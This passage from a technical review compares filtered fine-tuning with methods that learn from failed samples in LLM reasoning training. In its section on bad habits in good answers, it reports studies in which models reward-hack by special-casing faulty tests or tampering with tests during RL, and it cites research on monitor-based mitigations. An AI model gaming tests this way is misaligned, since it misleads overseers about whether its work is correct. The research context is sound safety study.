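A parity puzzle is an extreme case where final answers give almost no guidance. The question is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. A wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, and including a correct number helps only if every other choice is also correct. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about 0.000002 for a list of 20. Barzilai and colleagues consider this unusual, because a wrong reasoning step normally lowers the chance of a right answer.

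Training can also settle on the wrong steps in a very small problem. Suppose there are two equally common questions, and the model ignores the question and writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts "1, 1" for both questions and "2, 2" for only the first. Always writing "1, 1" would give a pass rate of 100%, but if the starting model chooses 1 for less than a third of its digits, training leads it to always write "2, 2", with a pass rate of 50%.

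With a starting probability of 0.30, for example, the model succeeds 30% of the time after a first digit of 1 and 35% of the time after a first digit of 2. The better solution looks worse because the model rarely completes it.

This result depends on pooling the accepted samples from both questions, 87% of which come from the first question at the start. If each question instead contributed equally, with the second supplying only "1, 1" answers, 1s would make up 58% of the training data and training would move the model toward the better solution. Keeping the same number of correct samples per question can therefore affect which reasoning the model learns, as well as which questions it learns to answer.

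### Bad habits in good answers

Even a perfect check of the final answer may let through reasoning that encourages bad behaviour. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They studied *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong in each problem. The model could pass every test only by writing special code for the faulty case.

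The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered with an added instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten samples per problem and selected honest solutions, using a language model as judge and checking by hand. This left 146 samples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these samples with the added instruction removed.

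The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every training example ended in an honest solution. The model cheated less when the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before the code. Half of the kept rationales mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In some, the model considered special-casing but then wrote an honest solution. Because the training prompts lacked the instruction, the model learned to produce such reasoning without being asked.

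Azarbal and colleagues also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from hidden patterns in another model's text. Because this usually requires the two models to share a base, the team trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 samples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect.

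Training on the code without the rationales would be a more direct test, but the researchers did not try it. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the effect explains why leading models cheat today.

Ordinary filtered fine-tuning trains on the same prompt that produced the sample, as in the version where cheating fell. But STaR's rationalization removes the hint before training, as this experiment removed the instruction. Training on rationales written to justify a known answer may likewise teach the model to justify answers it has not worked out.

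*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that can reduce gaming by sampling with prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training with prompts that permit it. An earlier post on the method, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, includes an experiment in which a judge with an exploitable scoring rule picked the best of 50 samples from GPT-4.1-mini. Fine-tuning on the judge's picks increased gaming of the rule when sampling and training used the same prompt, but reduced it when the training prompt asked for gaming.

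Filtering can also let bad samples through in reinforcement learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that hacking emerged in four of ten runs even though researchers had screened out every successful hack. This happened because samples that solved the problem and also tampered with the tests still passed the screen.

### Credit for individual steps

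Failed samples, conversely, can contain sound steps. Suppose the model answers the percentage question with "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 8 × 4 = 32." Both steps before the multiplication are correct and useful, but the filter discards the whole sample.

One way to find the mistake is to have the model finish the solution many times from each point. The share of completions that reach the right answer is the *value* of that partial solution, and the amount a step changes the value is its *advantage*. In this example, the value might be 0.25 at the start, 0.90 after "5% is 4", and 0.02 after "8 × 4". The opening then has an advantage of +0.65, and the multiplication has an advantage of −0.88.

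*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The researchers fine-tuned the two models on these problems and solutions, then sampled more solutions from the fine-tuned models.

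They first showed that false positives can do harm. Training on more of the model's own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. To test whether bad steps were responsible, they inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions that still reached the correct answer. Training on these solutions produced a worse model than the one that had generated the samples.

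In one solution from the paper, the model reaches the correct answer despite a faulty step. Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $45 from her family. The model correctly works out that she needs another $5, but along the way it states that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total. An answer key can't detect this error because it covers only the final answer, but the value of the partial solution drops at that step.

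To use failures, Setlur and colleagues turned to *direct preference optimization* (DPO). This method trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Their per-step version works as follows:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. At each step, estimate the chance that at least one of five completions would reach the right answer.
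3. Find the first step where this chance is lowest, and cut the solution off after it.
4. Train the model to prefer a correct solution to the shortened wrong one.

Cutting the solution short keeps the steps after the mistake out of training. In the paper's theory, the two texts in a pair share an opening and differ only at the next step, which makes DPO equivalent to weighting each step by its advantage. The practical version only approximates this, because any sound steps before the mistake remain in the rejected text.

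Setlur and colleagues measured the eightfold efficiency gain in their paper's title by plotting test error against the number of synthetic problems. Ordinary fine-tuning needed about eight times as many problems to match per-step DPO, and about twice as many to match training on the model's own correct answers.

In the paper's fitted curves for ordinary fine-tuning, error falls in proportion to D⁻⁰·¹⁵ on GSM8K and D⁻⁰·⁰⁵ on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times as much data therefore removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also excludes the compute used to sample completions at every step.

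How the researchers paired the samples mattered a great deal. Ordinary DPO, which compares whole correct and incorrect solutions, did not improve on the fine-tuned model. It favors every step in the correct solution and penalizes every step in the wrong one, so, like a single mark for the whole solution, it can't separate good steps from bad ones. Adding pairs that rejected bad steps from correct solutions lowered the error on MATH further, which suggests that false positives and failures both contain useful information about individual steps.

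Step values can also be misleading. If the model usually reaches the right answer despite a pointless step, that step gets a high value and training reinforces it. In a small path-finding task, per-step DPO helped a model that had trained only briefly on correct solutions, but did not help once the model had memorized them.

### The cost of measuring steps

Step values are much harder to estimate in long solutions, because each step usually changes the chance of success only slightly. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured these changes for three reasoning models on five sets of competition problems. With 16 completions from each point, they could tell only 2.3–24.0% of the changes between neighbouring steps apart from random variation.

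In one solution by Qwen3-14B, the value fell from 0.891 to 0.188. This overall decline was easy to detect, but no single step produced a clear drop. The average change per step was about −0.05, and detecting a change of that size reliably takes roughly 1,600 completions at each point.

Xiong and colleagues therefore compare the value at each step with the value at the start of the solution, not at the previous step. They label as bad the first step where the value has clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting level, and ignore later steps. They use these labels to train a small add-on that rejects bad steps while the model is answering. The add-on raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points and made the model generate 21–40% more text. The experiment shows that the labels are useful, but it doesn't test them as training data for the model itself, which stays unchanged.

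### Masking bad steps in failed runs

A cheaper approach is to ask another language model which steps are bad. Slinko and colleagues do this in step rejection fine-tuning, which trains on both successful and failed attempts at software repairs. A critic model, Claude Sonnet 4, labels each step in a failed attempt as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then maximizes

sum over steps t of w(t) × log π(step t | everything before it),

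where w(t) is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others. A harmful step stays in the text that the model reads, so the model can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. Unlike per-step DPO, this method never pushes the probability of a bad step down directly.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts from an existing dataset. Labelling the failures cost $660. They tested each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

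| Training data | Issues resolved | pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| Failed attempts | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed attempts, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successful attempts (plain filtering) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| All attempts | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked in failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4% | 41.2% |

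The paper reports that a model trained on all attempts without masking resolved 28.5% of issues. Plain filtering raised this by 2.4 points and step rejection by 3.7, a difference of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The two methods had the same pass@7, so step rejection's advantage over plain filtering appeared only in single attempts.

Even without masking, training on failed attempts alone gave about 90% of the improvement that came from training on successful ones. The researchers checked 20 attempts and counted at most 24% of the steps in a failed attempt as mistakes. Much of what the model needed to learn, such as how to search files and run tests, probably appears in both kinds of attempt.

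Step rejection used twice as many attempts as plain filtering, which could explain part of its small advantage. The full dataset contained nearly 10,000 successful attempts, enough for a comparison at equal size, but the researchers did not run one. In a cleaner comparison that used only failed attempts and repeated the training, masking improved the average by 1.1 points, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.8.

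The critic was also unreliable. Compared with human labels on 444 steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may explain why the result fell to 29.4% when the steps it flagged in successful attempts were masked too. But the critic flagged only 4.1% of those steps, so the drop of nearly three points is larger than one would expect from the lost data alone.

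A stronger teacher model wrote all the attempts, so the experiment is a form of distillation. A model's own failures might contain fewer steps worth copying, especially on tasks where it rarely succeeds.

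## Measured comparisons with methods that use failures

In most direct comparisons, training on failures as well as successes beats filtered fine-tuning, by margins ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to about 11 points. The gap is small when filtered fine-tuning keeps drawing new samples from a large pool of questions, and wider when it trains repeatedly on old samples. Some of the widest gaps come from studies in which filtered fine-tuning barely improved the model, so they may reflect a weak baseline as much as the value of failures.

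### Expert iteration against PPO

In an early comparison, training on failures brought little benefit. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of school-level word problems. For expert iteration, they drew 96 samples per question, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them, repeating this until accuracy levelled off. For PPO, they drew four samples per question and trained on both correct and incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding.

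| Starting model and test | Size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, GSM8K | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, GSM8K | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Pretrained only, GSM8K | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| Pretrained only, GSM8K | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| Pretrained only, SVAMP | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| Pretrained only, SVAMP | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

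Expert iteration did better than PPO in four of the six comparisons and trailed by one point in the other two. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that neither method explored far beyond the solutions the pretrained model could already write, which left PPO little room to show an advantage. They also point out that maths problems involve no external randomness, and imitating successes is known to work well in such settings.

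When both methods started from the fine-tuned models, expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, though a run of either method took about a day. In a GSM8K experiment without human solutions, expert iteration used about as many samples as PPO when it drew four samples per question instead of 96, but its final accuracy was a few points lower.

Training on successes also increased variety here. Pass@96 for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 80% with expert iteration and to 77% with PPO. But the starting model had already been trained for four passes over the human solutions, and a checkpoint from halfway through that training scored 76%. So part of the increase was a recovery of variety lost in the earlier fine-tuning.

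### Filtering with fresh samples

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with GRPO under the same conditions. In each iteration, the current model wrote four samples for each of 1,024 questions, drawn from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT trained only on the correct samples. The model took several training steps on each batch, so by the later steps the samples came from a slightly older version of the model. A variant, RAFT++, corrected for this with the importance weights and clipping that PPO and GRPO use.

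The scores below are average single-sample accuracies on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Treatment of failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | reward of −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | compared with a learned baseline | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | rejected half of each pair | 48.8 | not reported |
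| GRPO | compared with the group average | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | reward of −1, on questions with mixed results only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. Adding importance weights and clipping to RAFT raised the scores by 3.8 and 1.7 points, so correcting for slightly old samples mattered more than using failures. Importance weights without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT.

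RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy also dropped much faster. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failures help to maintain exploration. However, they recovered some exploration without failures by raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probability of a token in a correct sample rise further before the update stops. On the Llama model, this kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training.

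Plain REINFORCE used failures too, yet it did worse than RAFT++ on both models. The reason is probably how it weights them. Suppose the model draws four samples for the percentage question:

| Samples | RAFT weights | REINFORCE weights | GRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and three wrong answers | 1 for A, 0 for the rest | 1 for A, −1 for the rest | 1.73 for A, −0.58 for the rest |
| Four wrong answers | 0 | −1 each | 0 |

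When a question has a pass rate of 0.25, all four samples are wrong 32% of the time. At 0.05, this rises to 81%, so most of REINFORCE's updates on that question only make wrong answers less likely.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether such questions were the problem by removing parts of the data when training the Llama model with REINFORCE. Leaving out questions with only wrong samples improved the training reward most. Leaving out those with only correct samples did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO beats plain REINFORCE mainly because it ignores questions on which every sample fails.

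Giving wrong answers a reward of −1 was less harmful on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where REINFORCE at least beat plain RAFT. This fits Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that penalizing wrong answers works best when the model already puts substantial probability on good alternatives.

### Filtering with stored samples

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much wider gap on a synthetic counting task. In a typical problem, the model might have to take the whole numbers from 1 to 50, keep the multiples of 7, double each one, and add the results, which gives 392. Every answer is a single whole number, so a program can check it exactly.

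The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and both methods used the same training questions and checker. Filtered fine-tuning used 192 samples per question, drawn once from the original model. Chaudhry kept every correct sample except exact duplicates, and ran 27 trials to choose the learning rate and number of passes over the data. GRPO used a single published recipe without further tuning. It ran for 300 steps, each using eight questions with eight new samples per question. The table gives greedy accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three training runs.

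| Training questions | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 with one to seven correct samples out of eight | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

The original model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning had almost no effect on greedy accuracy. It did raise single-sample accuracy at temperature 1, from 42.5% to 51–54%. But a control run that rewarded the model only for stating a final answer reached 60.3%, so this gain may have come from better formatting.

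When GRPO was trained on questions of mixed difficulty, 85% of its gain came from the 100 hardest test problems. The original model solved 29% of these problems, the filtered models 23–30%, and the GRPO models 41–58%.

GRPO apparently made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, without extending the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the original model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%.

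The GRPO models also wrote longer responses, so more of them hit the length limit, and cut-off responses counted as failures. The limit doesn't explain the GRPO models' lead, because they would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off response from the filtered models had been correct and every one of their own had been wrong. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off too many responses for the results to support a conclusion.

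Another possible explanation for GRPO's advantage is that it concentrates on questions of intermediate difficulty, because it learns only from questions with mixed results. Chaudhry tested this with the set of 73 questions, predicting before training that giving the filter only such questions would close most of the gap. But the resulting model scored 2.7 points lower than the one trained on the full mixed set.

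Resampling helped somewhat. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, each using samples from the latest model, raised accuracy on the 73-question set from 66.9% to 70.1%. That recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, although evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The repeated version also trained for more steps and used more samples.

The remaining 7.7 points combine several differences that the experiment does not separate:

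- GRPO learned from failures and compared samples within each group.
- It refreshed its samples 300 times, compared with three.
- Its learning rate was five times as high.
- It drew 19,200 samples, compared with 14,016.
- The filter's training set contained far more solutions to easy questions than to hard ones.

On the mixed set, both methods drew 19,200 samples and used the same learning rate, yet GRPO still led by 9.2 points. This makes differences in sample count and learning rate less likely to be the main cause of its lead.

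The excess of easy samples remains a plausible explanation. Hard questions made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, or 7%. Keeping at most ten correct samples per question, as ReST-EM does, could have raised that share to about 30%.

The imbalance probably matters more as training continues, because a stored file keeps its original proportions, while GRPO stops updating on a question once all new samples for it are correct.

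### Why the two gaps differ

When Xiong and colleagues tested filtering, they drew new samples from hundreds of thousands of questions in every iteration, so the model seldom trained on the same solution for long. Chaudhry trained for four to eight passes on a fixed set of filtered solutions to at most 100 questions, and therefore sees no contradiction between the two results. The wider gap shows that one batch of samples from the original model was not enough in this setting, but it does not show that using failures adds 11 points.

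The small number of questions can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO trained on the same ones. It used each question in the mixed set about 24 times, but with eight new attempts each time. Testing a filter that also drew new samples at every step would show how much the new attempts contributed, but Chaudhry did not do this.

The correct-only runs by Zhu and colleagues come closest to that missing test, though on different tasks and models. They used fresh samples throughout and came close to PPO on MATH with one attempt per problem, but not with many. Fresh samples may therefore close most of the gap in first-attempt accuracy but leave a gap in the variety of answers.

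Tuning also affects which method performs better. Chaudhry tuned the filter but not GRPO, which makes GRPO's lead more convincing. HexIt found the opposite ordering, but did not tune the policy-gradient settings.

### Using failures to train a checker

*V-STaR* (2024) extends STaR by using failures to train a second model, which judges whether a solution is correct. This model learns from both correct and incorrect samples, using DPO to prefer the correct ones. The generator still learns only from correct samples, so the failures don't change how it writes. Both training sets grow as the generator produces new samples in each round.

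The second model doesn't need an answer key, so it can also be used on test questions, where it picks the best of several answers from the generator. If the generator answers the percentage question eight times, a random pick would be correct 25% of the time, and picking a correct answer whenever there is one would succeed 90% of the time. The gain depends on how well the second model recognizes correct solutions.

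*V-STaR* outperformed both STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. Some of that advantage comes from drawing several responses at test time, which takes more compute than generating one. But V-STaR also made better use of the extra samples than majority voting or rejection sampling fine-tuning with a learned checker. Training checkers with DPO produced better ones than the usual method of training them to classify each solution as right or wrong.

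### Pairs of right and wrong samples

Another approach puts the failures directly into the model's training as the rejected halves of preference pairs. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a loop that does this:

1. The current model writes several rationales and answers for each question.
2. A program pairs samples that have correct answers with samples that have wrong ones.
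3. The model trains on the pairs, and the improved model begins the next round.

For a correct sample w and a wrong sample l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β × log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β × log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]),

where π_ref is the model from the start of the round, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when w becomes more likely relative to l, even if both become less likely.

Suppose the pair is A and C from the percentage question, with β = 1. If A's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and C's falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the model gives the correct response A half as often. To discourage this, the method adds the loss from ordinary fine-tuning on the correct sample, divided by the sample's length. This term rises from 1.61 to 2.30. With equal weight on the two terms, the total rises from 2.30 to 2.48, so training would no longer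 favour the change.

This combined loss adds a comparison with failures to filtered fine-tuning. Pairing also limits how often easy questions enter the data, because a question with no wrong samples supplies no pairs. A question with no correct samples supplies none either, so the method has the same difficulty with very hard questions as filtering does.

Pairs without the extra term have produced mixed results. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO scored 48.8 on the Qwen model, lower than plain RAFT's 52.3. Setlur and colleagues got no improvement from pairing whole solutions, but pairs that isolated a faulty step did help.

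### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from failures by maximum likelihood, the same principle as ordinary fine-tuning. Negative-aware fine-tuning starts from the fact that the old model is a mixture of its correct and wrong responses:

π_old = p × π₊ + (1 − p) × π₋,

where π₊ is again the old model's distribution of correct responses and π₋ is the matching distribution of wrong ones. For the percentage question, these are:

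| Distribution | A | B | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correct responses | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong responses | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If two of the three distributions are known, the third follows. The method treats the model being trained, π, as the current estimate of π₊, which implies an estimate of the wrong-answer distribution:

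π₋ = (π_old − p × π) / (1 − p).

Training raises the log-likelihood of correct samples under π and of wrong samples under this implied π₋. At the start, π equals the old model, so the probability of C under π₋ is 0.50. If training lowers π(C) to 0.20, the probability under π₋ rises to (0.50 − 0.25 × 0.20)/0.75 = 0.60. Raising the likelihood of wrong samples under π₋ therefore lowers their probability under π.

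Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on failures alone produces exactly π₊. In the example, it would give C and D zero probability and recover the four-to-one ratio of A to B, even though the training data contained neither A nor B. The ratio comes from the old model's probabilities, which the program saves when it draws the samples.

The push against failures also has a built-in limit. If R is the current probability of a wrong sample divided by its old one, the sample's log-likelihood gradient has weight

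−p × R / (1 − p × R).

For C, this is −0.33 at the start and about −0.03 once C's probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.05. Old failures therefore lose influence as the model stops producing them, much as they do in TOPR.

The practical algorithm applies these ratios to individual tokens. If R exceeds 1/p, the implied probability becomes negative, so the algorithm enforces a small positive minimum. It also skips questions whose samples are all right or all wrong, and gives hard questions more weight. With the weight √((1 − p)/p), the first update is identical to GRPO's. The methods differ only when they reuse samples, because GRPO cuts off updates that have moved too far, while negative-aware fine-tuning gradually weakens the updates from failures.

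On Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, negative-aware fine-tuning clearly beat filtered fine-tuning and matched or exceeded GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant. Chen and colleagues conclude that filtered fine-tuning performs worse than reinforcement learning mainly because it doesn't use failures. This comparison is stronger evidence than the results with stored samples, because filtered fine-tuning also used new samples in each iteration. However, negative-aware fine-tuning also gives extra weight to hard questions, which may account for part of its gain.

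### A small penalty on stored failures

In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use failures while keeping the dataset fixed, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Their method maximizes log π(y) for each correct sample and −0.2 × π(y) for each wrong one. The second expression cannot exceed zero, which prevents the runaway push that plain negative rewards cause on old samples. The downward push on C's log-probability starts at 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 and falls to 0.01 if C's probability drops to 0.05.

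Liu and colleagues define the penalty using the probability of the whole response, so it would almost vanish for long answers. A 1,000-token response has a probability of only about 0.00004 even if the model gives every token a probability of 0.99. The penalty can have a substantial effect only if the program applies it to individual tokens or rescales it for length.

The model wrote eight samples for each of 3,000 MATH questions or 4,000 questions from NuminaMath, another mathematics collection, and then made three passes over them. The scores are single-sample accuracies averaged over seven mathematics tests.

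| Model | Training questions | Original | Filtered fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 43.0 | 37.9 | 44.0 |

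RIFT won every comparison, usually by two to four points. But filtered fine-tuning used five times RIFT's learning rate, so the difference isn't due only to RIFT's use of failures. The last row suggests that this rate was too high for at least one model, since training on its own correct answers lowered its score by five points.

The paper also reports a larger gain, 19.1 points in pass@8 for the first model in the table, but this is probably a mistake. The filtered scores used to calculate it are identical on all seven tests to the single-sample scores of Qwen3-1.7B.

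The size of the penalty made little difference. Values of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 gave average scores between 36.8 and 37.5, a difference similar to the variation between repeated runs. RIFT also beat DPO in every setting, but this DPO baseline paired each sample with the dataset's own solution instead of pairing right and wrong samples. It preferred the sample if it was correct and the dataset's solution otherwise. Whenever the sample was correct, the model was therefore trained to reject a valid written solution.

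### Imitating wrong reasoning

The methods above make failed samples less likely, or use them to train a separate checker. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models to imitate failed samples. The samples came from Qwen3-8B, not from the models being trained, so this was distillation. One dataset contained mathematics problems and the other questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Each had equal numbers of samples marked right and wrong.

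Tian and colleagues trained five models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on either the right or the wrong samples. The table shows how many points, on average, training on the wrong samples added compared with training on the right ones.

| Training questions | Mathematics tests | General reasoning tests | Planning and medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.6 | +12.0 | +4.1 |
| MMLU | +2.0 | −2.4 | +1.4 |

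Correct samples worked better on the kind of question used in training, but wrong samples worked better on other kinds. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong samples contain many valid steps and more varied reasoning, so the model is less likely to memorize a narrow style. Overfitting late in training can't be the whole reason, because the gap was already present after five of the 20 passes over the mathematics data. At that point, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong samples scored 44.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 30.3% when trained on correct ones.

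However, many of the "wrong" samples may have been right. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics failures (71%) to a faulty answer key or to a program that misread a correct answer. For MMLU the share was 23%, and the benefit on other kinds of question was much smaller. The large gain in mathematics may therefore come more from recovering good solutions that the checker rejected than from imitating mistakes. The paper also doesn't report matching the right and wrong samples by question, so the wrong ones may have come from harder or more varied problems.

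Even real failures can contain behaviour worth copying, as in the software repairs that Slinko and colleagues studied. But those attempts also came from a stronger teacher model, so neither experiment shows that a model benefits from imitating its own mistakes.

### Which failures to use

Training on failures can also undo earlier progress. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) started with three models already trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then trained them either to imitate wrong reasoning, following Tian and colleagues, or to prefer their own correct samples to various wrong ones, using DPO. Scores are averages over seven tests.

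| Training after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Imitating wrong reasoning | 37.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ordinary failures | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO with plausible failures | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

Imitating wrong reasoning lowered the overall and mathematics averages of all three models but raised the average on the two non-mathematics tests for two of them. This partly agrees with the pattern that Tian and colleagues found.

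The plausible failures came from a separate model, trained to write well-formed, coherent solutions with wrong answers. Di and colleagues argue that ordinary failures are too easy to recognize, so a model learns little from being trained to prefer correct samples to them. Plausible failures were the only kind that improved all three models, but the gains were just 0.2 to 0.6 points. The experiment lacks a version that trains only on the new correct samples, so the gains may not come from the failures.

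### Results by source of samples

The next table arranges the measured results by how each study obtained its samples and what it did with the failures.

| Study | Freshness of samples | Use of failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | new each round or batch | PPO compares them with a learned baseline | expert iteration ahead in four of six comparisons |
| Xiong and colleagues | new each iteration | GRPO gives them negative weight | GRPO ahead of RAFT++ by 0.2 and 0.8 points |
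| Chen and colleagues | new each iteration | fit an implied distribution of wrong answers | ahead of filtering, level with or ahead of GRPO |
| *V-STaR* | collected over several rounds | train a separate checker | ahead of STaR and filtering, with extra samples at test time |
| Chaudhry | stored for the filter, new each step for GRPO | GRPO gives them negative weight | GRPO ahead by 8.4 to 10.9 points |
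| Liu and colleagues | stored | small, bounded penalty | ahead of filtering by 1.8 to 11.4 points, at a different learning rate |
| Tian and colleagues | stored, from another model | imitated | better on unfamiliar kinds of question, with many samples probably mislabelled |
| Di and colleagues | stored, partly from another model | imitated, or rejected in pairs | ordinary failures harmful after GRPO, plausible ones slightly helpful |
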